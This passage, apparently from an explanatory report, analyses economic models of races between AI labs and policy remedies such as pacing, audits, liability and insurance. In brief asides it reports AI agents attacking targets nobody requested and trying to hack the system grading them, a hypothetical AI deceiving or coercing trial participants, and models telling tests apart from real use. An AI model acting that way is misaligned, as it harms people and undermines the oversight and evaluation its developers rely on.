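| Average delay before news arrives | Every equilibrium races to disaster if trust is below | Stopping first can pay if trust is above |
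|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The intermediate zone is gone by the time the delay falls to 1. If the delay is 2 and trust is 50%, two willing firms have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

Shortening the delay from 4 to 1 increases the trust needed to avoid certain disaster. Suppose trust is 8.3%, the delay is 4, and the firms expect to stop together. One firm could instead continue until it had proof that the other had stopped. If the other has stopped, waiting reduces the first firm's payoff from 10 to 4.1, because disaster may come before the proof does. If the other never stops, waiting raises the payoff from 0.74 to 1.18. Weighted by probability, the loss is 0.49 and the gain is 0.40, so the firm stops without waiting for proof.

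When the delay falls to 2, waiting for proof becomes safer and yields 5.5 if the rival has stopped. The weighted loss is then 0.38, less than the gain of 0.40, so both willing firms wait for the other to stop, and neither does. When the delay falls to 0.5, a willing rival would respond quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

In this example, faster news can prevent an early stop only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. These figures are low because racing is so dangerous that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth a lot. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the range would be about 34% to 42%. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore backfire even between firms that trust each other moderately, but not at higher levels of trust.

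Monitoring can also burden everyone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training AI would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

A company that pauses its research can usually resume it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. The threshold could represent progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, or how well prepared institutions are.

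There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the gap widens. If the firms pause above the threshold, they remain exposed until safety catches up.

Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, tied firms that have reached the threshold advance together at the speed of safety. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed, and the leader may slow down until the other firm catches up.

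Let α be the rate at which a firm's capability raises its own profits, and β the lower rate at which its rival's capability reduces them. The hazard may change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Three outcomes are possible when speeds depend only on current capabilities and safety:

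| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two boundaries | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below it, each firm prefers a joint race to joint pacing. The upper boundary is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses the full benefit of its own faster progress, while its rival's progress still hurts it.

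Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Two tied firms at the threshold each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, again measured against current profits. Each would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20 against 0.10, and the threshold is 0.20. The leader gets 0.345 if it races straight away. If it paces instead, it gets 0.370 if its rival will also pace after catching up, but only 0.340 if its rival will keep racing. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

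Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by slowing down to match it. If the hazard is constant and safety advances at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A greater hazard also favours pacing. Patience helps if the hazard grows during a race, since patient firms give more weight to later danger.

But safety research cannot always rule out a race. If the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In that case the firms would get ahead of safety only slowly, so racing would also be less dangerous.

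The starting point also matters, because pacing can be an equilibrium for firms close to the threshold but not for firms far above it. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9 wherever the firms are above the threshold. Two tied firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, during which racing would have increased their profits by 13%. If they start so far above the threshold that the wait would be longer, they race forever.

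Firms can also sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever after any departure from it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, tied firms at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both prefer it to racing. The difficulty is getting both firms to expect permanent pacing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A threat to retaliate works less well if a firm can race in secret. AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a firm deploys a new model. During the lag, its rival can't see the new model, and the model has no effect on profits or risk.

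A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead until its rival finds out. Even if the rival starts racing immediately, it cannot close the gap while both go at full speed. The leading firm may then earn higher profits until disaster strikes.

With the same values and a constant hazard, the longest lag at which the firms can still sustain pacing is:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag | Extra profit from a secret race of that length |
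|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

The last column compares the firm's profit when its secret lead first appears on the market with the profit it would have earned by pacing. If the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing, even a small hidden lead is enough to tempt a firm to race. A firm has no reason to race once the hazard reaches 1, even if nobody would notice.

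Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside the companies and reveal each company's progress before deployment. This would shorten the lag and let firms sustain pacing at lower hazards. Their example is METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models.

Models may be dangerous even before they are deployed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face in which AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. If a model can cause a disaster while it is still secret, a firm that understands the danger has less reason to race in secret. If it races anyway, its rival and the public may be in danger before they know about it.

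### The calls to pace the frontier

If the Davos statements were sincere, the model suggests that the companies were in the region where both racing and pacing are equilibria. Firms in the racing-only region wouldn't want their rivals to join them in slowing down, and firms in the pacing-only region wouldn't need to wait for each other. This inference is loose because executives may have other reasons for what they say, and the models leave out much that could affect their companies' decisions.

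In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the statement didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and a policy adviser who had talked to many of the signatories said they did not want a pause.

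Amodei went further in September and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* reported (Berkowitz, 2026). Two of Amodei's rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, supported the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Hassabis thought the details needed work but called the direction correct, according to *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

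These endorsements could help each company to expect restraint from the others, but they are easy to make. A commitment that rivals can check is more useful. Amodei's plan begins with such a commitment. Anthropic promised, without waiting for other companies, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), reports that such evaluators have started work and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors.

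The other parts of the plan require coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Countries may find it harder than companies to trust each other. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Fudenberg and Koh think their models might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where each government would have to judge whether the other was willing to stop.

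Both models also assume that the rivals know how dangerous the technology is. In practice, rivals disagree about the danger and may misjudge it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A company that underestimates the danger will continue longer than it should under the stopping rule.

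### Do the restraints protect incumbents?

Some critics suspect the companies have another motive. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own interests.

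*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* cannot settle this dispute because it assumes that both firms' profits rise when they advance together, so without a risk of disaster they would never want to slow down together. The general model in *Racing to Ruin* allows for a case closer to the critics' concern, in which each firm loses more from its rival's progress than it gains from its own. Both firms then earn less when both advance, so they would welcome a joint halt even if the technology were perfectly safe.

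In both papers' models, no new firms can enter the race. An agreement between two leaders restrains the most advanced work only until another firm overtakes them, so it may eventually need rules that bind newcomers. Those rules could prevent a disaster but also protect the leaders from competition.

The effect of limits on AI development on competition would depend on what they restricted. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed, and a leader that slows down for it eventually loses its whole lead. Amodei, by contrast, wants coordinated pacing to give companies more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A cap on the most advanced systems would let other firms catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress would keep firms in their current order, so the critics have a stronger case against the second kind of limit.

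### Restraint that is still too risky for everyone else

In both papers, the firms fear a disaster only because it would end their own profits. They give no weight to other people's injuries, deaths or lost savings. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms gave some weight to those losses.

Even complete cooperation between the firms doesn't solve this problem. In the market-share example, the two firms together would do best by accepting a 22% chance of disaster. If they decide separately, every equilibrium carries at least a 44% chance, even with perfect monitoring and complete trust. Fudenberg and Koh also find cases in which tied firms can both earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing, so better cooperation can increase the danger.

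Pacing exactly at the threshold carries no risk in the model, but the firms will do it only if they gain more from it than from racing. In the example where the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, suppose that the hazard rate is constant at 0.4. Each firm then gets 0.417 from a joint race and 0.400 from pacing. That gain of about 4% is enough to make them race until disaster strikes, which takes 2.5 units of time on average. If faster progress benefited no one else, the race would do more harm than good once the disaster's harm to outsiders exceeded about 70% of what one firm gets from pacing.

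## How much is due to rivalry and how much to uncounted risk

When an AI lab speeds up and so raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin the whole industry, it harms its rivals in two ways. It lowers their chances of leading the market by improving its own, and it puts their businesses in danger along with its own. A lab may therefore go too fast because it wants to lead the market, because much of the danger it adds falls on others, or for both reasons. These causes need different remedies, because making market leadership depend less on speed would leave the second in place, and making each lab answer for its rivals' losses would leave the first.

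*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three racing labs to calculate how much rivalry and uncounted risk each contribute.

### Three labs and one prize

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a lab chooses only its capability research share, x, which stays constant throughout the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, firms watch each other and can stop or change speed.

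A larger research share ends the period sooner, but less than proportionally. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only four months, from 18 to 22, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab has more of it at each stage.

Danger comes both from using a model of a given capability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Delay gives researchers more time to learn but also adds months of exposure. In Gan's main case the learning matters more, so going slower is safer.

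If the hazard rates over the period add up to H, the chance of disaster is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. An H of 1.39 gives a 75% chance.

If no disaster happens, each of the N labs has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π, such as commercial leadership. A logit contest awards the prize, which means that the odds between two labs depend on the difference between their arrival dates, T:

pₙ = e^(−κT(xₙ)) / Σₘ e^(−κT(xₘ))

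Here pₙ is lab n's chance of winning, and κ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time. If κ were zero, all three would have equal chances whatever their speed.

A disaster at any lab destroys the stakes of all of them. Lab n's expected payoff is

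e^(−Σₘ H(xₘ)/N) × e^(−rT(xₙ)) × (B + Πpₙ)

The first factor is the chance that no disaster happens, where each lab's development contributes one Nth of the total hazard. The second discounts later payoffs at a rate of r per month. The third is what the lab can expect to own.

### What a month of delay has to bring

V is the amount by which the total hazard, H, falls if all the labs arrive one month later. When H falls by 0.01, the chance of survival rises by about 1% of its previous level, so a lab can compare V directly with the percentage of its payoff that it would lose by waiting. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month and Π at three times B.

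Suppose first that a common rule sets one research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. If they all arrive a month later, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and each loses only r by waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

V ≥ r = 0.25% a month

Now suppose that the labs decide separately, but speed has no effect on who wins the prize. A lab that delays alone still loses r. It reduces the total hazard by only V/N, because the other labs keep their pace. It accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r, or

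V ≥ Nr = 0.75% a month

In a race, the lab also gives up part of its chance of winning. Between equal labs, a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(N − 1)/N², or about 1.7 percentage points. Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's stake, B + Π/N, gives the loss as a fraction of what the lab expects to own:

κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

The symbol π stands for the prize's share of everything the labs could own at the end, which is one half here. The loss is 2.5% of the lab's stake, on top of the 0.25% it loses by waiting. The lab accepts the delay if V/N covers both, or

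V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

Gan calls these thresholds hurdles. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires. In the main case, V is higher when the labs go faster, so they slow down only until V falls to their hurdle, and a higher hurdle means a faster race.

### Removing one cause at a time

A fourth case completes the comparison. Suppose the labs still compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds instead of a third of it. The hurdle is then 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75%. Gan's formulas give these results:

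| | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, the chance of disaster is 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the contest's share is about 65%.

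The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds demands three times as much safety in return for any sacrifice, including a lower chance at the prize. The contest makes the hurdle 11 times as high, raising it from 0.25% to 2.75% when labs count all the hazard they add and from 0.75% to 8.3% when they count a third. The uncounted hazard makes the hurdle three times as high, with or without the contest.

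Removing the rivalry first would close 91% of the gap, while removing the uncounted risk first would close 61%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because much of the danger depends on both causes at once, so removing either one would eliminate that part.

If computing power keeps doubling every six months, a research share of 0.06% after 69 months amounts to more than all the computing power a lab had at the start, so research would not halt even at that share. The result depends on such growth continuing for nearly six years. Gan also considers a milder common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months. Under this rule, the labs put 7.7% of their computing power into research, and the chance of disaster is 47%.

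Even the full common rule is best only for the labs. If a disaster also caused other people nine times the labs' losses, and those people gained nothing from faster progress, counting their losses would cut the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.025%. People who would benefit from the technology lose something with each month of delay, and counting that loss would raise the hurdle. Gan's model leaves out both effects.

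### A contest fitted to an assumed speed

None of these percentages comes from data on real labs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan sets κ at whatever value makes the labs choose it. At that speed V is 8.3%, and discounting and uncounted hazard account for only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the rest. The contest therefore makes up most of the hurdle largely because of how Gan fitted κ.

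The results depend heavily on κ. If the contest were half as sensitive to head starts, the labs would put 8% of their computing power into research, and the chance of disaster would be 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, they would put in 95%, and the chance would be 81%. Evidence on how much commercial advantage a few months' lead brings would narrow this range, but the model contains none.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of disaster at full speed. Each month of delay now removes less hazard, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. Under the refitted value of κ, a one-year lead raises a lab's odds by only about 12%. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done before correcting for uncounted hazard and 20% if done after, for an average of 44%, so uncounted hazard is the larger cause on average.

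If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and uncounted hazard would by themselves push the labs beyond a 50% research share. Anyone who puts the danger that low does not need rivalry to explain the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were between 5% and 10%, but those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, for which the figure should be higher.

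The fit also fails when the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in less time, so finishing sooner avoids more exposure. With a nine-month period, V peaks at a research share of 16%. A lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better by slowing almost to zero or by going as fast as possible. This gap is serious because the median forecasts Gan cites for the period's length run from 9 to 18 months.

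Gan responds by keeping κ at 0.075 for these shorter periods. The labs then race at a 95% research share, and removing the contest first still closes 91% to 92% of the gap. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the assumed speed than against the role of the contest.

A 95% research share leaves no computing power for customers, since safety research takes the other 5%. Labs in the model can do this because their payoff doesn't include revenue earned during the contest. Real labs need that revenue to pay for chips and electricity, so the model probably overstates the research share they would choose.

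### More labs, or one that holds back

Adding labs raises the hurdle through both causes. Each lab accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard, and each has more rivals to take the prize from. Gan finds:

| Racing labs | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a more divided industry is more dangerous, but their firms split a fixed pool of resources. Here, each new lab brings its own. The table assumes that four labs together are no more dangerous than two at the same speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest peaks at three labs, and labs may slow down as others join. The total danger still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to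 five.

One lab acting cautiously alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if all three made the same cut. The rivals slow a little because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a disaster.

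This lowers the cautious lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%, and its expected payoff by about a fifth, even after allowing for the lower risk of disaster. If all three labs made the same cut together, each would expect more than three times what it gets in the race. But they would not keep a voluntary promise to do so, because at that speed a month of delay is worth only 0.25% and each lab would gain by speeding up.

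Milder restraint works no better. A lab that limits itself to 10% achieves 30% of what a rule limiting every lab to 10% would. With three labs, a slight slowdown by one even makes its rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than three times a lab's ordinary business. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals do not respond to a slight slowdown.

### Publishing every finding

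Gan identifies one arrangement that would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule without setting their speed. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier. Research by one lab would then bring every lab's arrival forward equally, which would remove the contest because no lab could get ahead.

Sharing a frontier would also remove the uncounted hazard. When a lab works on its own frontier, it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. When three labs share a frontier, one lab's extra research moves the common arrival date by only a third as much as it would have moved the lab's own. The benefit the lab gets and the hazard it counts are then both a third of the full amount, so it weighs them as the whole industry would and stops where V = r.

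In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, making capabilities public usually makes a race more dangerous. The teams in that model learn only how far ahead their rivals are, while Gan's labs also learn how to catch up.

In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. If a lab released its findings late, it would keep a head start, and private research would restore part of the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The result also doesn't show that labs would agree to publish. With identical technology they might compete away much of their profit, and each would be tempted to hold back its best work.

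### Requiring more safety research

A government might find it easier to require safety research than to limit speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share and keeps the other assumptions, the labs respond by racing faster:

| Required safety share | Research share in the race | Chance of disaster in the race | Chance of disaster under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
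| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The requirement makes the race safer, but the labs undo part of the benefit by moving faster. As they learn more about safety, each further month of delay removes less hazard, so they have less reason to wait. In a related calculation, Gan makes safety research more productive without changing its share, and the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

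These results depend on the assumption that only a rule can change the safety share. In the model, serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff, so a lab free to choose would move the computing power it uses to serve them into safety. Real labs lose revenue when they do this. A model that included this revenue could show how much safety research labs would choose to do on their own, and therefore how much a requirement would add.

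### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord, which calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company. The first is internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator who independently assesses the controls, and the fourth is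 a committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models or how much computing power it may use for research. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because a racing lab's hurdle stays at 8.3%. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but in the model the chance of disaster is 53.6% even with a safety share of 25%. Gan also expects no slowdown from writing the four layers into law, since each lab would still choose its own speed.

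This verdict follows almost directly from the model's design, since a lab in the model decides only on its research share. The text allows development to slow in a way the model does not. Companies are supposed to monitor models during training and fix what they find, and a company that suspended a training run to fix a problem would lose time. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model.

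The accord lets each company decide when a problem is serious enough to stop for, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties. A company that stopped while its rivals continued would be in the position of the single cautious lab. The audits may not help rivals trust one another. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that outside evaluators could reveal each company's progress to the others, but under the accord auditors report to the company's own board, and the company does not have to publish their reports.

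The government did not offer a common rule either. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the day of the signing, Trump said it would not limit AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December the six companies agreed on dates, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. By the end of 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

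The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could discuss a common limit on research at those meetings, but Gan cites a law firm's warning that even meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

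## Ways to make contestants count the harm

The audits in the White House accord do not make a company pay for the danger it creates. A rule can do that by changing what a contestant gets if it wins, loses or causes an accident. The illustrative race between two firms, in which the winner's speed is also its chance of an accident, offers a simple test of such rules. If losing costs a firm nothing beyond the prize, both firms choose the speed

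y = V / (3(V + L))

V is the prize, and L is what the winner loses in an accident in addition to the prize. When V is 100 and L is zero, the risk is 33%.

### Liability, and firms that cannot pay

Suppose an accident would do 10,000 of harm to outsiders. A law that makes the winner pay for that harm raises L to 10,000, and the risk falls to 0.33%. After an accident, a court only has to decide who caused it and how much harm it did, and nobody has to tell the firms how fast to go.

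But a firm that owns only 100 apart from the prize cannot pay 10,000. For that firm L is 100, so the risk falls only to 17%, and the victims of an accident would recover 1% of their losses. The firms would be no more careful if the harm were 20,000.

Lawyers call a firm judgment proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that an injurer treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to those assets. In one of his examples, an electricity company worth $100 million is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost others billions. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

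The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law sets a speed limit of 10% and a firm that exceeds it is liable for everything it owns. If both firms keep to the limit, each expects 45. A firm that broke it would expect at most 42, at a speed of about 14%, so both comply. With the same assets of 100, the risk is now 10% instead of 17%, because a firm that complies escapes liability. But the court has to know what speed is reasonable, and the victims of a careful firm get nothing.

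Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company or shareholders. If those parties had another 900 at stake and could control the firm, the risk would fall to 3%. He suggests criminal penalties for people who fear prison more than bankruptcy.

Limited liability also changes how risk aversion affects a contestant. In the 1995 model by Skaperdas and Gan, rivals borrow to compete and the loser defaults. Two risk-neutral rivals each spend a third of the prize, while two risk-averse rivals, whose satisfaction grows with the square root of their money, each spend half. The risk-averse rivals spend more because the loser ends up with nothing however much it spent, so extra spending costs a contestant money only when it wins and can best afford it.

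In the accident race, the same risk aversion makes a firm with assets of 100 more careful, because an accident would ruin it. The risk it takes falls from 17% to 10%. A firm with nothing to lose but the prize still runs a 33% risk.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. The developer would go bankrupt, or no working court would be left to make it pay. A firm that expects no working court to be left treats L as zero, and the risk goes back to 33%.

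### Penalties for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for such risks while they can still pay. When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the hundred victims would therefore receive another $20 million.

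Suppose that in the race nobody can collect anything after a disaster, but a near miss is twice as likely as a disaster and leaves the prize intact. A penalty of 5,000 per near miss would then equal full liability for a harm of 10,000. The firm can pay at most 200 (its own 100 plus the prize), but even a penalty of 200 lowers the risk from 33% to 6.7%. If near misses are only a tenth as likely as disasters, the same penalty lowers the risk only to 28%.

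Weil acknowledges that developers who expect no warning shots have little reason to fear the penalty. Developers might also prevent warning shots without removing the danger, for example by training a system to avoid small, visible failures. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he answers that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the harm is linked to the catastrophic risk. Courts would find that link hard to measure.

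American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. One objection is that a jury cannot estimate a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem and have to solve it before any system has failed.

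Legal scholars also disagree about whether a developer should pay for harm it causes despite being careful. Weil favours strict liability, which would make it pay, because negligence rewards only well-established precautions and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence, partly because it takes more account of what outsiders gain from a risky activity. A developer that pays for all the harm it does but captures only part of the benefit may do too little of the activity. Weil would subsidise those benefits separately.

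Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, when society depends on them to find those risks. Weil's penalty could discourage them further, because a developer that recorded a near miss would be creating evidence for a $2 billion claim against itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work in advance. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier given liability a supporting role, which prompted Weil's reply.

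No liability rule in this debate covers the harm a contestant causes by making a rival hurry, which it does whenever it speeds up. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and causes an accident. A court could hold OpenAI liable, but not Meta.

### What an insurer has to see

If firms are too poor to pay for an accident, the law can require them to buy insurance. Shavell finds that this works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can backfire if they cannot.

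Suppose that an accident would cost outsiders 100 and each firm must buy full insurance against it before the race. If the insurer can see each firm's speed, it charges faster firms more, and the risk falls to 17%, as it would under liability. If it cannot see speed, it charges every firm the same premium, about 17. Each firm then pays the same whether or not it causes an accident, so the firms go back to a speed of 33%. Uninsured firms with 100 of their own money at stake would be safer.

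With a harm of 10,000, an insurer that cannot see the firms' speed would have to charge each about 1,667, so neither would enter a race for a prize of 100. That may be the right result if the race is so dangerous. But if the insurer can see speed, two firms that move at 0.33% pay about 16.5 each and still expect to gain 33. The insurance requirement therefore gives firms a strong reason to make their precautions visible.

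Weil proposes requiring insurance cover that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it convinced an insurer to cover it or persuaded investors to put up enough capital for the developer to insure itself. Insurers would struggle to set the price, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

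There may also be too little insurance to buy. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against AI developers, cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is one precedent. It made American nuclear operators buy insurance up to a limit and freed them from liability above it. Weil rejects that model for AI because developers would again ignore the largest losses.

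Shavell (2004) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that a minimum asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance where insurers cannot observe care. In the race, requiring contestants to hold 1,000 would lower the risk to 3%. But such requirements exclude small firms however they behave. Shavell's earlier article describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. An owner able to pay $100,000 might run the plant responsibly and still fail a $2 million asset test.

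### Sharing the prize

A smaller prize makes firms more careful only if they would lose something besides the prize in an accident. When L is zero, the risk is V/(3V), or 33%, for a prize of any size, because halving the prize halves both what a firm gains by overtaking its rival and what it would lose in an accident. If L is 100, halving V lowers the risk from 17% to 11%.

Giving part of the prize to the loser works differently. Suppose the loser receives a share σ of the prize if the winner is safe, and both get nothing after an accident. When both firms move at speed y, winning is better than losing by (1 − y)(1 − 2σ)V on average. A small increase in speed, ε, raises a firm's chance of winning by ε/(4y). Half the time the firm would have won anyway, and the extra speed then adds ε to the risk of losing its own part of the prize, (1 − σ)V. The firm stops speeding up when

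(1 − y)(1 − 2σ)V / (4y) = (1 − σ)V / 2

The prize cancels out, which leaves

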